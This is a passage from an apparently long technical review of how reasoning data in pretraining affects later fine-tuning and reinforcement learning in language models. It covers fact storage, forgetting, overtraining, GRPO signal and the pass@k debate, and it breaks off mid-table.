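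So fine-tuning taught the models how to answer questions but didn't reorganise what they had stored. For this reason, Allen-Zhu and Li recommend moving more question-and-answer data into pretraining. But their results show that early questions aren't necessary, because five varied biographies followed by ordinary fine-tuning worked better than one biography with early questions. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which adapts the same biographies, also treats varied wording as crucial to learning facts instead of memorising text.

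Varied biographies of some people also improved accuracy on others. When the pretraining data included five varied biographies for each of another 100,000 people, accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the original people's biographies hadn't changed and the model never trained on questions about them. Web text already describes many people and events in many ways, so early questions may add much less to a real corpus. This would fit Patel and colleagues' experiment, in which training on questions and answers barely improved factual recall.

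Questions also made up about 80% of the entries in the mixed-training experiment, far more than in any ordinary corpus, and accuracy rose with their share. The model first learned answers from the questions and only later connected them to the biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to a student preparing for an exam from past papers.

Training order can also matter after ordinary pretraining. *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners* (2024) reports that training on questions before new documents works better than the usual order, but leaves the effect on reasoning to future work.

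*Rote Learning Considered Useful* (Wu, Das and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the claim that fine-tuning comes too late. The researchers made a pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter model memorise invented facts, each written as a name, a meaningless marker and an answer. One pass of fine-tuning on half the facts, with a single meaningful question, then raised average accuracy from 36% to 76%. More memorisation helped. For facts about authors, accuracy on new wordings was 35% after three passes of memorisation and 98% after 20.

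The two results can be reconciled. Wu and colleagues' format puts the answer almost immediately after the name, so the model can't link it to a series of other attributes instead. Their models had also already learned from ordinary pretraining how people talk about mothers, authors and capitals. Fine-tuning may therefore let a model use a memorised fact if the model has linked that fact to the right name.

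Storage in usable form is a good explanation for facts, but its equivalent for reasoning is less clear. Perhaps a model that has seen a method in only one kind of solution during training can't apply it elsewhere. Answering each of Allen-Zhu and Li's questions required recalling a single stored attribute, with no calculation.

### Less to learn in fine-tuning

A more direct test of timing comes from *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, by Baek, Maini and colleagues. They pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens, mostly general text, and mixed in one of three specialised datasets of about 300 million tokens each. They then fine-tuned on the same dataset and compared the result with a model that had seen it only in fine-tuning:

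| Specialised data | Reduction in final loss | Saving in pretraining tokens | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-parameter model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic music | 2.0% | 1.75 times | 81% |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times | 23% |

The model with early music data needed about 114 billion pretraining tokens to match the result that the model without it reached after 200 billion, a 1.75-fold difference. On proofs, a model with early data beat a model three times its size without it. Early exposure to proofs also raised accuracy on a multiple-choice version of MATH by up to 6 percentage points.

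Baek and colleagues fine-tuned every model with repeated passes over the data until the loss on held-out text began to rise. They also tuned the learning rate. Both models trained on the same specialised data, and more repetition wouldn't have helped the one that trained on it only during fine-tuning. This makes the comparison a better test of the catch-up hypothesis than Akter and colleagues' doubled fine-tuning. However, the experiment didn't include reinforcement learning, and its main measure was loss.

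When music made up 5% of the pretraining data, the model was trained on it about 33 times before fine-tuning began. Surprisingly, it still overfitted less in fine-tuning than a model that had not been pretrained on the music data. At the same training loss, it had a lower loss on held-out music.

Baek and colleagues suggest that the general text in each pretraining batch keeps the model from memorising the specialised text. Fine-tuning lacks this general text, and held-out loss began to rise after about five passes. A model exposed to the specialised text early starts fine-tuning at a lower loss and needs less adjustment, so training can stop before much overfitting occurs.

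The same shorter journey should reduce forgetting. If fine-tuning changes the parameters by $\Delta$, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, approximate the damage to general ability as

$$\text{rise in general loss}\;\approx\;\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^{2}\,\kappa$$

where $\kappa$ is the curvature, or how steeply the general loss bends upwards in the direction of the change. Halving the distance moved cuts forgetting to a quarter if the curvature stays the same. Liu and colleagues' bound on forgetting expresses a similar idea through the starting loss.

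The measurements largely fit this account. Baek and colleagues found that early specialised data made little difference to loss on general text before fine-tuning, but models that had seen it forgot less afterwards. Liu and colleagues found that adding code to a 160-million-parameter model's training mix soon improved its results on code. The improvement in general ability after fine-tuning appeared only about 20,000 steps, or roughly 40 billion tokens, into the run.

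However, starting closer to the target isn't enough by itself. Liu and colleagues switched a model of that size entirely to code late in pretraining. After fine-tuning, its code loss was lower than the web-only model's (2.219 against 2.314), but its web-text loss was higher (5.369 against 5.254). The version with 20% code had lower losses on both, at 2.134 and 5.079. The full switch probably caused some forgetting itself, before fine-tuning started.

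If general text protects against memorising, adding it during fine-tuning should help too. Baek and colleagues tried this with 10% and 20% general text. It slowed overfitting, but a model without early exposure still did worse than one with early exposure and no general text in fine-tuning. They conclude that the timing itself matters and leave the mechanism open. But the pretraining mix with the most specialised data in this comparison was still 95% general text, so 20% is a weak substitute. A run with 95% general text in the later stage would be a fairer test.

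### When a late start works better

Early exposure helps more when the specialised data is less familiar. Baek and colleagues tested this with English-to-Japanese translation, varying how much Japanese the general text contained. As the share of Japanese fell from 10% to 0.1%, the benefit of including translations in pretraining rose from about 2% to 5%. By this reasoning, long reasoning traces should help more when the web corpus contains few worked solutions.

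The benefit of early exposure also depends on dataset size. With 300 million tokens of music, early exposure continued to help through 200 billion tokens of pretraining. With only 3 or 30 million tokens, the advantage shrank in longer runs and could turn into a disadvantage. For the 30-million-token set, pretraining on general text for 180 billion tokens and then adding music at a 1% share for the last 20 billion worked better. For the 3-million-token set, even this late start caused too much overfitting.

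Baek and colleagues blame excessive repetition, but that can't be the whole reason. A 1% share of the last 20 billion tokens is 200 million tokens, or about seven passes over the 30-million-token set. They also tried a 0.1% share of the full run, which gives the same number of passes, but the late start still beat the best of the runs that included music from the beginning. For a small dataset, it may help to concentrate the passes near the end, so the model has less time to forget the data.

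The best share also falls as pretraining gets longer. With the full music set, a 10% share did best up to about 30 billion tokens, 5% did best for much of the middle of the run, and 2% did best after about 240 billion. Baek and colleagues model held-out loss after $T$ tokens as a falling training loss plus a growing gap between training and held-out text. For a fixed share, this has the form

$$L_{\text{test}}(T)=A\,T^{-a}+C+G\,T^{g}$$

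where all the constants are positive. The first term shrinks as the model learns, $C$ is the training loss that never goes away, and the last term is the cost of memorising. Since $g$ is below 1, overfitting grows more slowly than the number of tokens, but eventually it outweighs the learning. A formula fitted to shares of up to 5% correctly predicted that a 10% share would start to overfit at around 70 billion tokens.

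The benefit grew with model size, up to 3 billion parameters. Larger models memorise a small fine-tuning set more easily, so they may gain more from first training on it mixed with other data during pretraining.

### An ability hidden until post-training

Long traces in pretraining seemed to help Akter and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter models only after fine-tuning. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects in Pre- and Post-Training*, by Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni, offers a mathematical account of how this could happen.

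The model is a single attention layer without the usual softmax, and its task is linear regression. A prompt contains pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, where $y_i$ is the product of the inputs $x_i$ and a hidden list of weights $w$ that the model has to work out. In pretraining, the model answers in one step. In post-training, it writes several intermediate estimates, which serve as a chain of thought.

Consider a single input direction. Let $s$ be the variance of the inputs in pretraining and $s+\delta$ their variance in the new task. With long prompts, pretraining teaches the model to divide by $s$, which is correct for pretraining prompts but gives an answer on the new task that is off by a factor of $\delta/s$. Each further step multiplies the remaining error by the same factor, so after $k$ steps it is

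$$\left|\hat{w}_k-w\right|\;\approx\;\left(\frac{\delta}{s}\right)^{k}|w|$$

Suppose the new task adds a variance of 0.5 to two directions, one common in pretraining and one rare:

| Variance in pretraining | Error on pretraining prompts | Error on the new task after one step | Error after three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Near 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | Near 0 | 5 | 125 |

The errors are multiples of the true weight. On familiar prompts, the model appears to have learned the common and rare directions equally well. On the new task, longer reasoning improves the answer in the common direction but ruins it in the rare one. Balanced pretraining data avoids rare directions, so it can prepare a model for later training without improving its score on familiar problems. But a one-step test on the new task would already reveal the difference, so whether an ability counts as hidden depends partly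 on the test.

By the same equations, supervised fine-tuning replaces what the model does in the directions its examples cover and leaves the other directions unchanged. The best examples are therefore those the pretrained model handles poorly, because they replace only behavior that needs to change. But a real fine-tuning set usually includes some weak and unrepresentative examples in directions the model already handles well.

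For instance, suppose the fine-tuning solutions move halfway to the correct weight at each step, and inputs in one such direction have a variance of 0.1. With enough long prompts, the model learns to multiply by 0.5/0.1, or 5. If the inputs at test time have a variance of 1, its first estimate is five times too large, although it was correct before fine-tuning. A small fine-tuning set changes what the model learned in only a few of these directions, but a large one can overwrite it in all of them. This is why Javanmard and colleagues warn that too much fine-tuning data dilutes the benefits of pretraining.

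In their simulations, the error did fall and then rise as they added examples. Some of the rise comes from double descent, a well-known effect in which error spikes when the number of examples roughly equals the number of unknowns and then falls again. But under strong interference, the error stayed above its earlier minimum even with very large datasets.

Javanmard and colleagues model reinforcement learning as training only on the error of the final answer. Near a solution, the curvature of this loss grows in proportion to $k^2\rho^{2k-2}$, where $k$ is the number of steps and $\rho$ is the factor that multiplies the error at each step. With three steps, this is about 0.56 in the common direction above and 5,625 in the rare one. To stay stable in the rare direction, training needs a step size about 10,000 times smaller, which leaves little progress in other directions. The theory therefore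 predicts that reinforcement learning needs a lot of data and works best on tasks that pretraining has already partly taught.

The conclusion is plausible, but the theory's mechanism is quite different from RLVR's. The theory includes no sampled attempts or rewards. In the theory, an unfamiliar task produces an unstable training signal, whereas in RLVR it may produce no signal. The analysis also assumes normally distributed inputs, unlimited pretraining prompts and a fixed pattern of zeros in the parameters.

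Javanmard and colleagues then tested a more ordinary transformer with 9.5 million parameters, still on regression problems. Adding fine-tuning examples first improved performance and then reduced it, while training on final answers kept improving performance as data increased. Both results fit the theory. But these experiments used only one pretraining distribution, so they didn't test whether balanced data creates a hidden ability. Javanmard and colleagues also cite Akter and colleagues' result as something their theory should explain, so it isn't independent confirmation.

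Their advice on small fine-tuning sets also only partly fits the results for the 8-billion-parameter models. Doubling the mixed-quality data lowered mathematics scores, but doubling the long, good traces raised them.

### Longer pretraining can make fine-tuning harder

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that more pretraining can make earlier learning more fragile, so what a model learns in pretraining may not last. They fine-tuned checkpoints from OLMo-1B's training run on the same instruction data. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token version did up to 3% worse on a test of instruction following than the 2.3-trillion-token version, and about 2% worse on science questions. Overall, it performed at the level of a model pretrained on half as much text.

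Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. They found no such decline in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, so the decline may start later in larger models, if it occurs at all.

In smaller models trained from scratch, adding the same amount of random noise to the parameters did more harm after longer pretraining. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. The accompanying theory, based on a two-layer linear network, explains why. The network learns strong patterns before weak ones. Learning a pattern of strength $\sigma$ lowers the loss by about $\sigma^2$, but also exposes the model to damage proportional to $\sigma$ times the variance of the noise, so for a weak enough pattern the damage is larger than the gain.

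Gentler fine-tuning reduces the harm, but sometimes the model learns the new task less well. With the learning rate tuned for each task, very long pretraining worsened general-text loss after fine-tuning on GSM8K and on code. It worsened loss on the fine-tuning task itself only for two classification datasets. The results are therefore stronger evidence of increased forgetting in overtrained models than of an inability to learn mathematics. Separately, *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports that longer pretraining can make OLMo less stable when fine-tuned on GSM8K.

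Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) later questioned whether the number of tokens is the real cause. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, they suggest that the cause may be the fall in the learning rate near the end of pretraining. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, sensitivity to noise stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose sharply when the rate fell. Forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

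It also doesn't fully explain why Springer and colleagues' smaller models became more sensitive with more tokens, since they all finished pretraining with a learning rate of zero. Longer runs spend more steps at low learning rates, so both the length of the run and the learning-rate schedule may matter.

Watts and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the overtraining paper, trained models with sharpness-aware minimisation. This method moves the parameters in the direction that most increases the loss, then uses the gradient at that point to update the original parameters. It favours flat regions, where small parameter changes raise the loss only slightly. After a 60-million-parameter model trained this way was fine-tuned on code, its loss on general text rose by about 0.1, compared with 0.5 for ordinary training. In a 1-billion-parameter model, using the method for only the last 50 billion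 tokens of training cut forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics.

*Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) finds that overtraining harms OLMo-1B less if fine-tuning moves gradually from general text to instructions, or keeps some general text throughout.

Early data can help even if overtraining hurts, because they affect different parts of the approximation for forgetting. Early exposure to the fine-tuning data shortens the distance $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ the model has to move, while long pretraining and a falling learning rate can increase the curvature $\kappa$. A developer could therefore include reasoning data from the start and still lose some of the benefit by ending pretraining in a sharp region, where $\kappa$ is large.

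### What would tell the explanations apart

The explanations make different predictions about when the advantage of early data should shrink:

| Experiment | Facts stored in usable form | Less overfitting and forgetting | Hidden ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune on plentiful new examples without repeating any | Advantage remains for facts the examples don't mention | Advantage shrinks | Advantage remains if the examples leave rare directions uncovered |
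| Replace early questions with varied paraphrases of the same web text | Advantage remains | Advantage mostly disappears | Advantage remains only if the paraphrases cover more kinds of problem |
| Compare recall of single facts with long calculations | Larger advantage in recall | Depends on which skills fine-tuning damages | Larger advantage in long calculations |

No single explanation neatly fits all of Akter and colleagues' results. The baseline's falling MMLU score looks like forgetting. The large lead over the baseline on AIME, where solutions are long, looks more like a reasoning ability the baseline lacked, although unfinished answers could explain some of the lead. Storage of facts probably explains the least, because the largest gain straight after pretraining was in mathematics.

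A useful next experiment would fine-tune the same baseline and reasoning-pretrained models on new long traces, without repeats and with the learning rate tuned separately for each model. Measuring loss on the training traces, unseen traces and general text would distinguish overfitting from forgetting. If the models reached similar losses on all three but still differed widely on long problems, a hidden ability would become the more likely explanation.

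## What reinforcement learning does with what pretraining supplied

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can reinforce only answers that the model already produces. If pretraining on reasoning data makes right answers more frequent, its benefit could therefore last or even grow during reinforcement learning.

Controlled experiments mostly support this idea, but several supplied the missing skill after pretraining, one with only 8.3 million tokens. This weakens the argument that the skill has to come early.

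### Eight attempts at a problem

In GRPO, the method that Akter and colleagues used, a group of attempts carries a signal only if it contains both right and wrong answers. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of a mixed group of eight is

$$1-(1-p)^8-p^8$$

For a batch of 128 problems, this gives:

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a mixed group | Useful groups in a batch of 128 |
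|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 10 |
| 10% | 57% | 73 |
| 50% | 99% | 127 |
| 90% | 57% | 73 |

At a success rate of 10%, the model gets a useful signal about 71 times as often as at 0.1%. At 0.1%, it needs 1,000 attempts on average to solve a problem for the first time. Raising the rate from 0.1% to 1% would hardly show on a benchmark, but it increases the amount of signal tenfold.

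The calculation treats each problem separately, but learning to solve easier problems can raise a model's success rate on harder ones. The model may therefore eventually learn from problems it could not solve at first.

### How much exposure is enough

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested this with 100-million-parameter models trained entirely on synthetic word problems. Each problem is a network of quantities linked by basic arithmetic, and its difficulty is the number of operations. A program turns the network into a story about zoo animals, schools or a film festival, so the same calculation can appear in different settings. A solution counted as correct only if every step and the final answer were right.

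In one experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations, all with worked solutions. Reinforcement learning then used problems from one of four difficulty ranges. On problems with 17 to 20 operations, the reward stayed at zero, as expected from the calculation for groups of attempts. On problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could sometimes solve, the reward rose steadily. Training on this range also improved the model on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the pretrained model had almost always failed.

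Another experiment tested transfer between settings. Pretraining included zoo problems of every length, but only the simplest school problems, with two operations each. Reinforcement learning then used equal numbers of zoo and school problems of all lengths. When school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model failed to learn the longer ones. At 1%, it learned to solve school problems with as many as 20 operations. In a corpus of 10 billion tokens, 0.1% is 10 million tokens and 1% is 100 million.

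The 1% figure isn't a general threshold. In a related experiment, school problems again made up 0.1% of pretraining but covered every length. Reinforcement learning on zoo problems alone then improved the model's results on school problems. The content of the rare examples evidently matters as well as their number.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the share of harder problems in pretraining, with about 7 to 10 operations, and gave every model the same reinforcement learning. These are the gains in pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations:

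| Share of harder problems in pretraining | Gain from reinforcement learning (points) |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.9 |
| 5% | 10.4 |
| 20% | 22.1 |
| 33.3% | 18.0 |
| 50% | 25.8 |

They conclude that reinforcement learning adds less as pretraining becomes more comprehensive. But on these longest problems, the models with the largest share of harder pretraining data gained the most. Those models were also ahead before reinforcement learning, so the gap between them and the models with the smallest share grew by about 20 points. This is good evidence that an early advantage can grow, at least in a small synthetic world. The experiment doesn't test the catch-up hypothesis, because the weaker models never received the missing problems before reinforcement learning.

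### Mid-training and reinforcement learning on one budget

Mid-training can supply missing problems later. To compare it fairly with reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues converted the cost of reinforcement learning into an equivalent number of mid-training tokens:

$$T_{\text{RL}}\approx\tfrac{5}{3}\,N\,r\,L$$

Here $N$ is the number of problems, $r$ the number of attempts at each, and $L$ the length of an attempt including the question. The factor of 5/3 accounts for the compute needed to generate each attempt and check it against a reference model, in addition to the compute for training on it. With six attempts of 2,048 tokens each, 100 steps of 1,024 problems use as much compute as mid-training on 2.1 billion tokens.

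The experiments started from a model pretrained on problems with 2 to 10 operations, and used mostly problems with 11 to 14 operations in both mid-training and reinforcement learning. At equal compute, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on problems with 15 to 20 operations. The compute budgets may not have been equal, however, because the paper's main description pairs 1 billion tokens of mid-training with 100 steps of reinforcement learning, which take about twice as much compute by the paper's formula. The appendix does list matching budgets.

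Spending 20% of the budget on reinforcement learning and the rest on mid-training gave the best pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations, while spending 80% on reinforcement learning worked better on longer problems. At budgets of 8.4 billion tokens and above, reinforcement learning alone had the highest pass@128 on the longest problems. Mid-training therefore seems to have saved compute here without giving the model any ability that longer reinforcement learning couldn't.

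### Choosing among formats

Pretraining also affects how a model writes its solutions. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) pretrained models on mathematical text and up to three collections of solved problems, each with a recognisable format. The solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 are written as code, in different styles, while those in OpenMathInstruct2 are in ordinary language. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained models, using GSM8K's training questions.

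Soon after reinforcement learning began, a 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three collections wrote almost nothing but TinyGSM-style code. The switch took less than one pass over the questions and coincided with the largest rise in accuracy. Much of the early gain therefore came from the model settling on a format it already handled well. Pass@64 fell slightly by the end of training, as the model's answers became less varied.

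Reinforcement learning usually favoured the most accurate answer format, but not always. A model trained on TinyGSM and four passes of OpenMathInstruct1 at first gave 62% of its answers in OpenMathInstruct1's format and 28% in TinyGSM's, then switched to TinyGSM's. A model trained with eight passes of OpenMathInstruct1 started with similar proportions, and its TinyGSM-format answers were still more accurate, but it settled on OpenMathInstruct1's format and its overall accuracy fell.

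The shift in format also depended on model size. A 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on the same three collections moved towards ordinary language, although this was its rarest format at the start and less accurate than TinyGSM. It still finished ahead of the smaller model. A small test run may therefore be a poor guide to which pretraining data a larger model will draw on.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the 1-billion-parameter models on MATH-500:

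| Solved problems in pretraining | Before reinforcement learning (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 4.8 | 9.6 |
| TinyGSM and four passes of OpenMathInstruct1 | 8.6 | 12.6 |
| TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 | 33.4 | 43.6 |
| All three collections | 33.4 | 43.8 |

Adding OpenMathInstruct2 to TinyGSM gave a lead of 28.6 points before reinforcement learning and 34 points afterwards. The advantage survived, but the model without OpenMathInstruct2 had little chance to catch up, because OpenMathInstruct2 includes problems based on MATH's training set, and neither TinyGSM nor the reinforcement learning covered such problems.

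A model doesn't always settle on one way of solving problems. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, devised arithmetic problems that disguise numbers as arbitrary symbols. Some problems give a starting number and ask for the result, while others give the result and ask for the starting number. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on solutions that worked forwards, backwards, or a random mixture of the two. Reinforcement learning then used longer problems, with these results:

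| Solutions in fine-tuning | Before reinforcement learning (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Backwards only | 24.5 | 50.8 |
| Forwards only | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| Both | 47.0 | 95.7 |

Before reinforcement learning, the model fine-tuned on both methods scored 10 points below the forwards-only model. Afterwards it scored 37 points above, having learned which method suited each kind of problem. Anyone choosing between the two by their earlier scores would have chosen the model that ended up weaker. No model developed a method that was missing from its fine-tuning data.

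These results support including varied solutions before reinforcement learning begins. They don't show that the variety has to come from pretraining, because Krishnamurthy and colleagues supplied both methods with just 2,048 fine-tuning examples.

### Why Llama and Qwen responded differently

Released base models of similar size can also respond very differently to reinforcement learning. *OctoThinker* compares Meta's Llama-3.2-3B with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B after the same training on mathematics problems. Qwen's answers gradually became longer and more accurate. Llama tended to state a final answer immediately and then repeat itself up to the limit of 4,096 tokens. Its scores barely improved, and fell on GSM8K.

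Differences in pretraining data are a likely cause, but Alibaba hasn't disclosed all of Qwen's data, and possible contamination with benchmark problems complicates the comparison. The OctoThinker team therefore changed Llama's training instead. They gave it 20 billion tokens of mid-training on various mixtures before reinforcement learning:

| Mid-training data | Result after reinforcement learning |
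|---|---|
| FineMath-4plus, a set of mathematical web pages | Slight gain, with very long, repetitive answers |
| MegaMath-Web-Pro, a better set of such pages | Large gain |
| The better pages with 10% short worked solutions | No further gain |
| The better pages with 10% long reasoning traces | Further gain, but unstable training |
| The better pages with 10% short solutions and 1% general instructions | Further gain after about 200 steps |

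The quality of the ordinary mathematical text mattered a lot. The short solutions may have failed to help on their own because they came from web documents and differed from the test problems. In later trials, datasets based on GSM8K and MATH worked better, and the benefit of question-and-answer data levelled off once it made up about 30% of the mixture. Long traces made answers suddenly grow longer during reinforcement learning. Raising the length limit in stages, from 2,048 to 4,096 and then 8,192 tokens, largely fixed this.

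The final recipe had two stages. Llama first trained on 200 billion tokens at a constant learning rate, mostly mathematical web pages, with 5% question-and-answer data. It then trained on 20 billion tokens at a falling learning rate, with long traces, short solutions or both. Before reinforcement learning, the 3-billion-parameter model's average on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 10.6 to 21.7 in the first stage. The second stage raised it to 23.5 with long traces, 25.5 with short solutions and 27.3 with both.

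Reinforcement learning reversed that order. The version with long traces did best and matched Qwen2.5-3B, although at 1 billion parameters it fell slightly behind the others. This resembles the benefit that appeared only after fine-tuning in Akter and colleagues' experiment. But the final comparison doesn't include a model that went straight from the first stage to reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from long traces and how much from 200 billion tokens of mostly web text.

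Adding ordinary mathematical text could also have a delayed benefit. In a separate run, models with 70 billion and 100 billion tokens of mid-training performed about equally before reinforcement learning, but the one with 100 billion did better afterward.

The experiment shows that later training can close a gap left by pretraining. But that training used 220 billion tokens, nearly five times as many as Olmo 3's fine-tuning on reasoning traces.

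### Useful habits and wrong answers

A much smaller intervention worked for a narrower task. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained the same two models, Qwen and Llama, on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 through (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after reinforcement learning Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%.

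Gandhi and colleagues traced the difference to four behaviors: checking results, abandoning a failing approach, setting intermediate goals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before reinforcement learning. Checking results and abandoning failing approaches became more frequent in Qwen as its score rose.

To test whether these habits caused the improvement, they fine-tuned Llama on a small set of Countdown solutions that displayed them. After reinforcement learning, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen, and it did equally well when every example ended in a wrong answer. When the reasoning section was filled with meaningless placeholder text instead, Llama's score stayed at roughly 30% to 35%, so extra length alone didn't help.

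Wrong solutions can help because reinforcement learning checks the answers itself. The examples only need to teach Llama to try combinations, detect failures and try again. Some of its attempts will then succeed, and the rewards will reinforce them. A trace with a wrong answer might be useful in a pretraining corpus for the same reason. However, this result comes from one game and doesn't show that accuracy is unimportant for teaching facts or methods.

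Gandhi and colleagues then tried a less specialised source, mathematical web pages. They selected pages that contained the habits and had a model rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers. A control set had the same format and size, 8.3 million tokens, but few of the habits. After continued pretraining on the habit-rich set and then reinforcement learning, Llama matched Qwen. It improved little when the control set was used instead.

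This separates the habits from familiarity with the question-and-answer format, which many comparisons of pretraining data don't do. It also favours the catch-up hypothesis, since a tiny amount of late training gave Llama what it had lacked. But Countdown requires little knowledge, so the same amount of data might help much less with advanced mathematics.

Some self-correction appears before any post-training. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), from Essential AI, tests 40 checkpoints of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, on six sets of problems. The researchers gave each checkpoint worked solutions containing a deliberate error, followed by the word "Wait,". The model recovered at least once in 231 of the 240 pairings of checkpoint and problem set. When the flawed solutions were the model's own, it recovered at least once in 154 of 240 pairings. Accuracy rose with pretraining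 compute, and its correlation with the logarithm of compute averaged 0.76.

Requiring only one recovery makes the test easy to pass, especially on the sets with thousands of problems. The test also counts every correct final answer as reflection, even if the model never mentions the error, and the added "Wait," prompts the model to reconsider. The results still show that reinforcement learning doesn't have to create self-correction from nothing, but they don't identify which pretraining texts it came from.

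### More pretraining, better results after reinforcement learning

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, measured how the amount of pretraining affects later gains. They used chess because a computer can verify every move and small models can play reasonably well. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games. They then fine-tuned the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and used reinforcement learning to reward them for solving puzzles.

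Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the pass@1 score roughly followed

$$R = f(L_{\text{pt}})+g(N,T)\left(\log_{10}C_{\text{RL}}-\log_{10}C_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where $L_{\text{pt}}$ is the pretraining loss, $N$ the number of parameters, $T$ the number of pretraining tokens, and $C_{\text{RL}}$ the compute spent on reinforcement learning. $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference amount. The function $f$ gives the score at that reference amount, and $g$ is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute.

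Models with lower pretraining loss tended to score higher after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation had a magnitude of 0.93 at the lowest reinforcement-learning compute and 0.99 at the highest. Pretraining loss predicted scores less well before reinforcement learning, so some differences between models became clear only later. Models with more pretraining also improved faster. The formula fits while scores are rising steadily, but stops fitting as models approach the maximum score on an easy benchmark.

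For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. In the larger models, reinforcement learning did little to improve pass@16, and extra pretraining often helped more.

The chess models saw no reasoning traces in pretraining, so these results show the value of more pretraining, not of reasoning data. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text, using checkpoints taken after 10 billion to 200 billion tokens. About 30% of that text came from a corpus they describe as Olmo 3's mid-training data, so it may have included some worked solutions. But they again compared shorter and longer training on similar data, rather than training with and without reasoning data.

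The chess results are also consistent with introducing reasoning late. The models learned to write reasoning traces during fine-tuning and kept the benefits of earlier pretraining on ordinary games.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches models to solve new problems or only makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve. The argument for the second view relies on pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it always solves one and never the other. Its pass@1 has risen from 5% to 50%, but its pass@128 has fallen from 99.9% to 50%.

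Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better when they had one attempt, but the versions without it overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts than its reinforcement-trained version.

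With so many attempts, a model might reach the right number by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that the base model had solved. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one solution was valid. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a model is very unlikely to pass a full set of software tests by guessing.

They also found that a base model gave high probability to solutions written by its reinforcement-trained version, which suggests that the base model could already produce them, though they checked only two problems. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, raised pass@k at every number of attempts they tested.

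Zhang and colleagues' results partly reconcile the two sides. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128 on problems as long as those in pretraining, as Yue and colleagues would expect, but it raised both on somewhat longer problems. Zhang and colleagues also cite ProRL and work by Yuan, Sun and their colleagues, which report large gains on synthetic tasks where the starting models did poorly.

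Studies conflict on whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. Yuan and colleagues found that it can. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found no improvement on chained problems unless fine-tuning had included some two-part examples. With those examples, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts.

Shen and colleagues saw both effects in chess. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already ranked highly. On harder ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three. But it also strengthened wrong moves, which helps explain why pass@1 can rise while pass@k doesn't.

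The dispute is partly about what counts as a new ability. A model that makes a correct move 1% of the time can already make it in one sense, but that is of little use to someone who asks once. Zhang and colleagues' models could already perform each arithmetic operation and learned to carry out longer sequences of them. That is a real gain, even though it depends on earlier training. Yue and colleagues' results don't establish a permanent limit. Pass@k improved slightly when they raised the number of attempts per problem in training from 8 to 32, and they left open whether a model trained for much longer would outperform the base model.

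### What each answer implies for an early advantage

If reinforcement learning only sharpens existing ability, the final gap between two models depends on which problems each can solve at all. Consider three models and suppose that sharpening works perfectly:

| Model | Problems it can ever solve | Success rate on those problems | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 40% | 80% |
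| B | 80% | 5% | 4% | 80% |
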